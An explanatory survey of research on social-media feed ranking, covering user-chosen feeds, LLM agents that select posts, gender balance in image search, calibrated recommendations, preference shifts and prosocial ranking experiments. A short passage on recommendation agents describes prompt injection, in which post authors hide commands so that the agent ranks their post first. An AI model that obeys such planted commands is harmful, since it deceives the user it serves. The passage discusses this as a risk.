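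The Bluesky interviews show that cost is a problem even for simple feeds, and personalised ranking for millions of people would cost much more. Critics also expect people to find the choice tiring, which is plausible because few people use the controls they already have.

Another worry is fragmentation. If everyone picks their own selector, people may see less of what others see. They may also see less from the other political side, as in the feed that Milli and colleagues built from readers' own answers. But engagement-ranked feeds already differ from person to person, so middleware wouldn't be replacing a feed that everyone shares.

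A recent German judgment may give platforms a reason to let users choose their own feeds. On 16 September 2026 a court in Frankfurt held Meta liable over scam posts that impersonated a financial education company. European law normally protects a service from liability for what its users post, but the court found that Meta's ranking and advertising systems gave it too much control over distribution for that protection to apply. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) reports that the judges contrasted Meta with services that leave the selection to their users, such as Mastodon and Bluesky. The judges wrongly believed that Bluesky's feeds were purely chronological. Hof argues that the same reasoning should cover custom feeds, because users choose those algorithms themselves, but the court didn't decide that.

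### Agents that select for the user

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose giving each person their own language-model agent. Ruth would tell hers what she likes and what she cares about, and it would find and choose posts for her. They argue that current recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in platforms, mistake behaviour for what people value, and weaken people's control over their own attention. Because an agent could work from what Ruth tells it, it would need to record less of what she does. It could also apply a standard such as honesty or respect across topics, which a keyword feed can't do.

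They acknowledge several difficulties, the first being how the agent would find posts to choose from. On Bluesky it could read the public stream, but Instagram is not obliged to give it access. If it could read only the posts Instagram had already selected for Ruth, it would have the same limits as the browser extensions that rerank X.

The second difficulty is the amount of computing required. X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the For You feed. At 75 words per post, an agent that read them all would have to process the length of a long novel before Ruth saw anything. It could use embeddings to make a shortlist first, but then it would not see any suitable posts left off the shortlist.

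The agent would also have to learn what Ruth wants, and people leave a lot out when they describe the feed they want. It could ask her questions or watch what she reads, though watching would bring back some of the surveillance the agent was supposed to replace. Because a language model takes in both instructions and posts as text, the author of a post can hide a command in it, such as one to put that post first. This is called prompt injection, and sellers and campaigners who now tailor their posts to the ranking algorithm would have a strong reason to try it.

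An agent also shifts power to whoever supplies it. Bekavac and Mayer examined files exported in September 2026 from Muse, Meta's personal agent. When Muse tried to open certain websites, including those of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, the system blocked it and gave "safety blocklist" as the reason. The files contain no explanation of why Meta had put news organisations on a safety list. If Ruth asked such an agent for the best reporting on an election, she could get a selection that excluded all three and not know it.

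## Accurate prediction and normative goals

Whoever controls a ranking, whether Instagram, a feed creator on Bluesky or an agent working for Ruth, has to choose its goal. The ranking could accurately reflect the world or the user's past behaviour, or it could serve a normative goal, meaning an aim about what it ought to show, such as equal numbers of women and men among pictures of engineers. Image search is a good place to study this choice because researchers can compare the results with employment statistics.

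### Women in image searches for occupations

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared Google image results for occupations with US employment figures. (Matthew Kay is a different researcher from Judy Kay, who designed scrutable user models.) In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 images for each occupation and had three people label the gender of those shown. They kept 45 occupations with clear enough labels.

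The share of women in the images was slightly lower than their share of the workforce. In an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the images would show women. There was also some evidence that the results exaggerated the majority gender's share, although it fell just short of statistical significance. The two effects added up in mostly male occupations and roughly cancelled out in mostly female ones.

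Raters also found pictures of the minority gender less professional and more inappropriate. Many of the pictures of female construction workers, for instance, were sexualised caricatures. A page of results can therefore have the right number of women and still misrepresent them.

To test the effect on viewers, the researchers first asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. The guesses were fairly accurate. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of eight images with a manipulated share of women and guessed again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second guess, so increasing the share of women on the page from 20% to 80% would raise a guess by about four percentage points. People guessed immediately after seeing a single page, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or whether years of searching would have a larger effect.

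Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 685 occupations and images from August 2020. Averaged across occupations, women made up about 46% of workers and 42.5% of the faces in Google's results. In an experiment with 423 people, those who searched for pictures of occupations then associated the jobs more strongly with one gender than did those who searched for news text or for unrelated objects. But *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that the first ten Google images for each occupation roughly matched the real gender distribution. The gap in Google's results seems modest and may depend on how many images one counts.

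In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. In sales, women were older than men in every census year studied, but Google's images showed the men as older. They also asked 459 people to estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. People who had just found a picture of a woman doing the job guessed 1.75 years lower than a control group, and those who had found a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own pictures, so some may have picked one that fitted what they already believed.

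### Choosing a target

Suppose that women make up 10% of the engineers in pictures on the web and 16% of working engineers. A search engine with 50 places to fill could aim for any of these results:

| Target | Women among 50 images | What the page reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The images that exist | 5 | How websites depict engineers |
| The workforce as it is | 8 | Who works as an engineer |
| Equal representation | 25 | A goal about who should be visible as an engineer |

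All 50 pictures could be relevant in each case, since every one shows an engineer. Making the search engine better at recognising engineers would not settle how many of the engineers shown should be women. Kay and colleagues describe the main options as accepting or exaggerating stereotypes, matching reality, and balancing the genders, without recommending one. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson hoped that designers would at least know the consequences and choose consciously.

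Matching the workforce's gender ratio is probably the best default for someone who wants to know who does a job, because the pictures affect what people believe. But a girl considering engineering would also see that few women do it. Showing equal numbers of men and women might encourage her, though it would be less accurate. If the 7% estimate applies here, viewers of a balanced page would estimate women's share of the job about 2.4 percentage points higher than viewers of a page that matched the workforce. A designer could reasonably accept an error of that size to get more girls interested in engineering, but these experiments did not measure career choices, so we don't know whether a balanced page would have that effect.

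Matching the workforce also requires decisions such as which country to use and whether to match age as well as gender. Whether representation is equal depends on whether one counts across all pictures or within each group of occupations. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two image generators, Ideogram and DALL·E 3, with Finnish employment figures. Women appeared in 52.6% of Ideogram's pictures, but their share ranged from about 8% in the most male occupations to 98% in the most female. Ideogram was therefore close to equal overall while roughly following the workforce within each group of occupations. DALL·E 3 missed both targets, showing women in only 3% of pictures for occupations that employ similar numbers of women and men.

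A normative goal can be unsuitable for a particular request. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) cites Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black German soldiers in the Second World War. Diversity was a poor goal there because the pictures were supposed to be historically accurate.

Researchers often don't justify their choice of target. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed work on image generators and concluded that equal shares and real-world proportions, as targets, both depend on a value claim. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user declare a target, such as equal shares of each skin tone, and measure how far the images are from it. This makes the choice visible and lets other people check the result, but two users with incompatible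 targets could both get a perfect score.

### A list that is right film by film

A similar conflict arises when a system tries to reflect a person's mix of interests. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Steck, then at Netflix, argues that if someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about seven of their next ten recommendations should be romances and three should be action films. But a recommender that ranks films by probability may choose ten romances even if all its probabilities are correct.

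Suppose that the viewer first picks a genre and then a film within it:

P(film) = P(genre) × P(film | genre)

If she has a 10% chance of picking the most popular film in whichever genre she chooses, the top romance has an overall probability of 0.07 and the top action film has 0.03. Using MovieLens data, Steck estimated that the tenth romance is about 2.1 times less likely than the top romance. Its probability is therefore 0.033, still higher than the top action film's. The ten most probable films are all romances, so an all-romance list is correct under the probability ranking principle.

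Steck adds a penalty for the difference between the genres a person has watched and the genres in the list:

C = Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q̃(g)], where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the person's history and q(g) is its share in the list. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Mixing a little of p into q gives q̃, which avoids division by zero when the list leaves out a genre. For a list of ten romances, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action, so the penalty is 0.7 log(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.003), or about 1.13. A list of seven romances and three action films has no penalty.

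The system then looks for the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) s − λC

Here, s is the sum of the predicted scores of the films in the list, and λ sets how much the proportions count. The table continues the example under the assumption that popularity falls evenly from the first film to the tenth in each genre.

| Romance : action | Predicted score, s | Penalty, C | Result with λ = 0.2 | Result with λ = 0.5 |
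|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 0.517 | 1.134 | 0.187 | −0.309 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.513 | 0.149 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.504 | 0.028 | 0.398 | 0.238 |
| 7 : 3 | 0.489 | 0 | 0.391 | 0.245 |
| 6 : 4 | 0.468 | 0.021 | 0.370 | 0.224 |

Without a penalty, the best list is ten romances. With λ at 0.2 it has two action films, and with λ at 0.5 it has three. The proportional list is only slightly less accurate here, since its probability of containing the viewer's next film is less than three percentage points below that of the all-romance list.

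Comparing every possible list would take too long, so Steck builds the list one film at a time, adding whichever film most improves the total. On the MovieLens data, setting λ to 0.5 reduced the average penalty for the top ten from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. With λ at 0.99, the penalty fell to 0.054, but recall dropped to 0.090.

Something similar may happen in image generators. If 70% of the people in an occupation are men, the best single guess is a man, and a generator that always made the best guess would never draw a woman. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney, given only the names of 67 occupations, drew a woman for 11 of them, although women make up 47.1% of employed Americans. Women are the majority in most of those 11 occupations, which fits this explanation, but Midjourney may simply draw too many men.

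The calibrated list summarizes the viewer's tastes more accurately, although its ten items are less accurate as separate guesses about what she will watch. Calibration also takes her past viewing as the standard. Steck warns that this can keep people in a filter bubble, and suggests mixing their history with a second distribution that gives every genre some weight. The designer then has to choose that distribution and how much weight to give it.

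The penalty could also use proportions that the person asks for. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending calibration to the topics people say they want. Ruth could then ask for half clocks and half local news, a split that the systems for typed requests could not guarantee.

### Keeping values out of the predictions

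One could reply that prediction and normative goals need not conflict if the system predicts as accurately as it can and its designers put their values only in the objective, the quantity it tries to maximise. Steck's formula comes close to this separation, since s predicts what the person will watch and λ sets how much the proportions matter.

Separating predictions from goals lets designers change the goal without retraining the model and see what they give up to pursue it. People who disagree about the goal can still agree on the predictions. For example, a search engine's designers can choose to show more female engineers without assuming that half of all engineers are women. If they changed the predictions instead, they would no longer know what people were likely to click, or how much engagement they were giving up.

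But the predictions also depend on value judgements, because someone has to choose the labels that the model learns from. Kay and colleagues asked people to rate sets of search results and to pick an image for a business presentation. People preferred images that matched the majority gender in the occupation, even after the researchers controlled for differences such as how professional the person looked. A model trained on these choices would learn to rank images of male engineers above images of female ones. It could predict perceived quality perfectly and still reproduce the bias in the ratings.

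To remove the bias, the designers would first have to decide which part of a rating was prejudice. The researchers could not tell whether raters thought the minority gender looked less professional because of stereotypes or because the pictures were worse. The designers would also have to choose the gender categories. Both this study and the later one of 685 occupations analysed only women and men, so a model trained on their labels could score well and still leave out everyone else.

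### Preferences that change with the feed

A recommender that predicts a user will like celebrity gossip may give her a taste for it by showing her more of it, in which case the prediction comes true partly because the system acted on it. Another recommender might have shown her local history and predicted the resulting interest just as accurately. We therefore can't judge which recommender served her better from accuracy alone.

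In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before a new recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They are most concerned about systems that maximise engagement over a long period, because these can increase engagement by making people easier to satisfy. If gossip fans watch more predictably than clock enthusiasts, turning a clock enthusiast into a gossip fan would count as a success for such a system.

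Their method first trains a model on what people have seen and chosen. The model estimates each person's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into predicted choices. The researchers then simulate the new recommender. The recommender shows a simulated person some items, the model and rule predict a choice, and the simulation adds that choice to the person's history. Repeating these steps lets the researchers see where preferences end up.

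To judge the change, they compare it with what they call "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. One baseline is the person's initial preferences. The other is how their preferences would develop if the recommender showed them items at random, which the researchers call a natural shift. The penalised system maximises:

E[r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uᵣₙ𝒹)]

Here r is the value of the item the person chooses. The formula measures this value using their current preferences (uₜ), their initial preferences (u₀), and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender (uᵣₙ𝒹). The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count.

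Suppose Ruth starts with a preference of 0.8 for clocks and 0.2 for gossip, and random recommendations would shift these to 0.6 and 0.4. One recommender raises her preference for gossip to 0.9, while the other leaves her preferences unchanged.

| Ruth watches | Value by her present preferences | By her initial ones | By her "natural" ones | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, after the shift | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
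| Clocks, with no shift | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Engagement alone favours the first recommender, but the total favours the second.

In the researchers' simulation, the long-term recommender without a penalty scored 7.49 for engagement, −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, but the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. A recommender that considered only the next choice also shifted users' preferences, though less strongly. The penalty still helped when the researchers trained the system on a model learned from recorded choices, without access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

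All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. The experiment shows that a system can learn to avoid the shifts its designers penalise, but not how often real recommenders cause such shifts or whether people would be better off with the penalty.

The choice of baseline is also a judgement. If the baseline is Ruth's initial preferences, the system will treat a new love of opera as a possible harm. Those preferences may also come from years of using another feed. A random recommender would influence her too, because it mostly shows whatever is most common in the catalogue. If 60% of the videos are gossip, Ruth's "natural" preferences will develop from watching a lot of gossip.

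Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Ideally, they would compare Ruth with a version of herself who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. Leaving out the penalty isn't neutral either, since it gives no weight to how the system changes people.

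Prediction and objective can still be separated in a modified way. The system would predict how each possible recommender would affect people's preferences, and its designers would choose among the results. But they would still need to decide which of Ruth's possible future selves should judge the outcome.

### Edits that record a wish

Suppose Instagram correctly lists "celebrity gossip" among Ruth's interests, since she watches it most evenings and would watch more tomorrow. She deletes the entry anyway and adds "opera", which she has never watched but would like to enjoy. If the profile is meant to predict what she will watch, both edits make it less accurate.

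But Ruth is telling the system not to act on the fact that she watches gossip, which she doesn't deny. Philosophers distinguish descriptions from requests by their "direction of fit". A description is false if it doesn't match the world, but an unfulfilled request isn't false. "Opera" can therefore be a sincere request from Ruth even though it would be false as a report of what she watches.

The edits therefore make the user model false only if the system treats them as predictions. It can avoid this by storing them separately from its predictions, as Meta's CLEAR system does. POPROX, the news recommender that Higley and colleagues built for research, also separates them. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics and can change the ratings later. One part of the system ranks articles by these ratings, another ranks them by what the person has clicked, and POPROX merges the results. It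 could record both that Ruth never opens articles about the arts and that she wants to see them.

Higley and colleagues had trouble deciding how much weight to give each ranking. They also found that few of the usual accuracy tests measure whether recommendations match what people have asked for. A test based on Ruth's past clicks would count every opera video as a mistake. It would make more sense to check whether opera appears in her feed and ask her later whether she still wants it there.

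Separate storage can create a different kind of inaccuracy. If "opera" appears under "Your interests" and an advertiser uses the list to find opera fans, the advertiser will mistake Ruth for one. And if Instagram removes "celebrity gossip" from the list but keeps using the prediction, Ruth will wrongly think it has stopped. A better profile would show both "You often watch celebrity gossip" and "You asked to see less of it".

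Keeping an accurate prediction alongside the user's request won't suit every deletion. If a system correctly infers from Ruth's viewing that she is ill, she may want it to forget the inference as well as stop showing her videos about the illness. Keeping the inference on record would defeat the purpose of her request. In this case she has a good reason to want a less accurate model, and the system should delete the inference.

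The opera entry is also relevant to the problem of preference shifts. If Ruth's feed shows her opera and she comes to love it, the system has changed her preferences. That shift would look suspicious compared with her initial tastes, and might also look suspicious compared with the effects of a random feed that contained little opera. But she asked for this change, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a taste for gossip that she never wanted. Her wish to like opera may come partly from earlier recommendations, so it isn't a neutral baseline either, though she can read and change it, unlike a simulation of her "natural" tastes.

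## Feeds ranked for social goals

Some problems with a feed harm only its user, such as showing Ruth too much of the opera she asked for. A feed that makes her despise people who vote for the other party also affects her neighbours, who had no say in what she saw. Several research groups have therefore ranked feeds for goals they chose on society's behalf, most often less hostility between political parties. These goals don't always match what people would choose for themselves.

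### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five ranking methods, three chosen from entries to a competition they held and two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, with a sample of 9,386 people who had kept a browser extension installed for at least a week.

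When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the top posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five rankings or to a control group. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so a slower feed can't explain the results.

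| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on hostility index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
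| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

"Bridging" means favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. For Diverse Approval, a language model guessed how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The post's score was the lower of the two:

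b(i) = min(D(i), R(i))

A partisan post rated 5 by one side and 2 by the other has a higher average than a post rated 3 by both, but its bridging score is only 2, so the second post ranks higher. Posts needed a rating of at least 3 from both sides to qualify. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predicted ratings against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

The surveys measured hostility by how warmly people felt towards each party's members, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the hostility index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 degrees.

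The experiment reduced the gap by 1.5 degrees, which is a very small effect. Assuming that hostility follows a bell curve, a random person shown the new rankings would be less hostile than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the same 1.5 degrees can be described as reversing about two and a half years of growth, which sounds more impressive.

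Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Someone who rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 20 has a gap of 60, which shrinks if she rates the other party higher or her own lower. The gap would be zero if everyone disliked both parties equally.

The statistical evidence for the result is also not very strong. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, so one could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hostility was lower with all five rankings than in the control group, which is reassuring, but a chance rise in hostility in that shared control group would have made all five look effective. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, three to four months after the new rankings began. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

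The new rankings had no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much opponents support it. Even people whose feeds contained extra news knew no more about the news. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100. People worry about hostility between parties largely because it might lead to violence or make compromise impossible, and the experiment gives no evidence that the new rankings made violence less likely.

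### What the new rankings cost

Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. In their announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers say they don't know why X differed. Since outsiders' rankings kept people on X longer than its own ranking did, X had apparently not found the best ranking even for its own business.

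People's reported experience of the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions covered whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes had the largest declines, at −0.068 and −0.064. News can be depressing, and these rankings also added posts from accounts people didn't follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued.

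The ranking that lowered toxic posts reduced hostility without a significant decline in users' experience. Another experiment suggests that people may prefer such a feed. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the first.

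The engagement-based feed in that comparison may have been easier to beat, because the researchers had built it themselves, whereas the Challenge competed with feeds that companies had spent years refining. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the study is a weak guide to platforms where supporters of the two parties meet more often.

The Challenge changed feeds only on desktop computers. It recruited people who spent at least 30% of their social media time on desktop, but their phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably weakened the effect. The organisers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what the ranking promotes. This is plausible but untested. Writers could also learn to sound compassionate and curious while staying as partisan as before.

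### Demoting hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) focuses on hostile posts rather than on promoting good ones. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title. A language model checked each political post in a person's X feed for eight attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

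The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days, and then a browser extension changed the feeds of some of them for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
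|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Adding and removing posts had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the posts themselves caused the change. But the estimates are imprecise, and the 2.11-degree change could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on anger had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured warmth after that survey, so the effect on warmth may have faded too.

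Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards opponents. The Challenge measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards opponents, which also shrinks when people cool towards their own side. The Challenge's 1.5 degrees is therefore not directly comparable to Piccardi and colleagues' result, although Stray and colleagues describe the two as similar.

There was no significant effect on engagement, but people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group. This drop of about a sixth may be due to chance, but a platform would want a larger study before ruling out a real effect.

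### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

Before these studies, the best evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election, which suggested that changing the feed did not affect hostility. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group, with no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes among 23,377 users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram and also found no significant change in hostility or political knowledge.

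These results are compatible with the Challenge's. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The Challenge found an effect of about 0.03, and their study could have missed an effect of that size in 2020.

The Meta experiments also tested a different kind of change. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts according to who had posted them, so a like-minded friend's holiday photographs moved down along with her political posts. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, and few came from opponents. Politics made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, but it averaged 32% among the people Piccardi and colleagues studied, who were chosen because they saw a lot of it. A ranking aimed at hostile posts has more posts to move in such feeds.

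Philine Widmer, an economist, and her colleagues suggest that the Meta tests came too late. In their experiment, described in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed adopted more conservative priorities and followed more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers suspect that early exposure permanently changes behaviour. New follows would be one such change, since a chronological feed still shows those accounts.

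This may explain why views on policy didn't change back, but it is less convincing for hostility. Stray and colleagues note that Widmer's experiment found no effect on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues, however, reduced that hostility in people who already used the algorithmic feed.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Besides reducing hostility, a feed could aim to help people agree or form accurate beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* announced in 2026 that simple changes to ranking could do both, but the numbers in the paper are less encouraging.

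In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short arguments. Half the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and half were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. About 1,000 new participants then stated their beliefs on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after reading three arguments on each topic.

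The researchers chose those arguments in five ways:

- at random;
- by total votes for or against, the same for everyone;
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, which they call personalised engagement;
- by the balance between liberal and conservative upvotes, which is a form of bridging;
- by upvotes from the other side and indifference on the reader's own side, to show people facts they might otherwise miss. They call this intelligence-based ranking.

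To compare the results, they repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition. The table shows how often a group with one of the two new rankings did better than a group with another method, so 50% is a tie.

| Compared with | Bridging: beliefs moved closer together | Intelligence-based: group's average became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Total votes | 38% | 17% |
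| Random choice | 35% | 67% |
| The other new ranking | 33% | 57% |

Bridging brought people together more than personalised engagement did, but less than showing them arguments at random. It may have done worse than random selection because its formula rewarded balance and ignored popularity. An argument with 10 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from liberals and 80 from conservatives. The rule in Diverse Approval, which uses the lower of the two ratings, avoids this problem.

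Intelligence-based ranking made people more accurate than personalised engagement ranking did, but not more accurate than ranking by total votes. The university's announcement reported more broadly that intelligence-based ranking beat both random and engagement-based ranking. Ranking by total votes did much better on accuracy than personalised engagement ranking, although people found its posts the least civil and the most emotional. Feeds may therefore need different rankings depending on whether the goal is civility, agreement or better-informed people.

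The accuracy results depend on only three predictions, so a ranking could do well by happening to push people in the right direction. The groups of 100 also overlap heavily, because each condition had only about 200 people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) is more careful, noting that neither new ranking was best in every situation and that effects varied by topic.

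People shown the feed ranked for personalised engagement found its posts more insightful than those in any other condition and gave them the most upvotes, but their beliefs ended up the least accurate and the furthest apart. A platform that chose its feed by asking users how insightful the posts were would have picked this one. Stated preferences can correct for clicks that users regret, but users can't report that a feed has misled them if they haven't noticed.

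### Readers with political sliders

If people could see and change the political slant of their feed, they might move towards a social goal by themselves. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), with 102 Americans in late 2021. (This is a different Liu from the one who tested YouTube's buttons.) Each participant voted on 30 political articles, one at a time, over about an hour. Half the participants also had sliders that showed how much of each of 11 topics, such as guns and taxes, they were getting, and how liberal or conservative their recommendations on each topic were. Moving a slider changed the recommendations immediately.

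The system scored each article like this:

s = 0.4 s_r + 0.6 × [Sim(u_t, a_t) + Sim(u_s, a_s)] / 2

Here s_r is the predicted probability of an upvote. The other terms measure how well the article's topic and political stance (a_t and a_s) match the reader's settings (u_t and u_s). The settings therefore counted for more than the prediction.

Each article had a rating from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). "Extremeness" is the average distance of these ratings from zero, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table groups people by the recommendations they started with.

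| Starting recommendations | Change in extremeness with sliders | Without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Most people with sliders moved towards the centre, but those who began near it tended to move away from it. Liu and colleagues think people may look for a certain level of extremeness. Each cell of the table covers only about 17 people, and the rise of 0.15 could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the fall in the group without sliders.

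The sliders made people more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were, but this did not lead them to choose more variety. On a scale of 0 to 1, political diversity fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them, so the sliders probably didn't cause the decline. Voting on articles seems to have been enough to narrow the selection.

Less extreme news can also be less diverse. Ten articles split evenly between ratings of −1 and 1 have an extremeness of 1 and a diversity of 0.43, while ten articles rated 0 score 0 on both measures. Someone who wants to reduce "filter bubbles" has to decide which set is better, and can't determine this from the readers' choices.

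### Who should choose the goal

Individual and social values agree more often than this dispute suggests. The young adults who built news feeds for Kim and colleagues cared about balance and accuracy, and the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit wanted fewer of the political tweets that engagement ranking chose. Demoting insults would probably please both most of these people and researchers worried about democracy. Individual and social values conflict when the social goal requires something people don't enjoy, such as more news or more contact with political opponents.

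One position is that the user's choice should prevail. Suppose Ruth thinks a party is a danger to the country and wants to read angry posts about it. She may be right, and a hostility index can't distinguish justified anger from prejudice. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but their measure would still count Ruth's anger as a problem, though she never asked anyone to reduce it. Some members of the Challenge team are now building Bluesky feeds that people can choose, which would be consistent with this position.

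The difficulty is that Ruth's choice affects other people. If she shares the angry posts, they reach people who didn't ask for them, and if she stops speaking to her neighbour, he is harmed too. The most hostile people are also presumably the least likely to choose a feed designed to make them less hostile.

This leads others to argue that shared harms justify limits on what a ranking may promote, whatever its users want. We don't let drivers decide how much their cars may pollute, and nobody can escape a hostile political climate by adjusting their feed. Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary, because platforms have little reason to give up engagement voluntarily.

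But limits need evidence of harm, and the experiments so far show changes of only a degree or two in how people feel, with no effect on support for violence. That might justify limits on threats, but hardly on ordinary partisan anger. A government or company with the authority to reduce hostility could also increase it without users noticing. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the same software made people colder towards their opponents when the researchers reversed it. Strict limits might also fail in practice. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, warns that a better algorithm has little value if users leave.

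A compromise is for society to set defaults collectively and let each person change them. In Meta's test of hidden like counts, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting they were given, so a default can influence many people without forcing anyone. Ruth could still switch to the angry feed, but she would have a real choice only if she knew what the default was for and could leave it easily. Dutch Instagram users got an easy way to leave the default only after a lawsuit.

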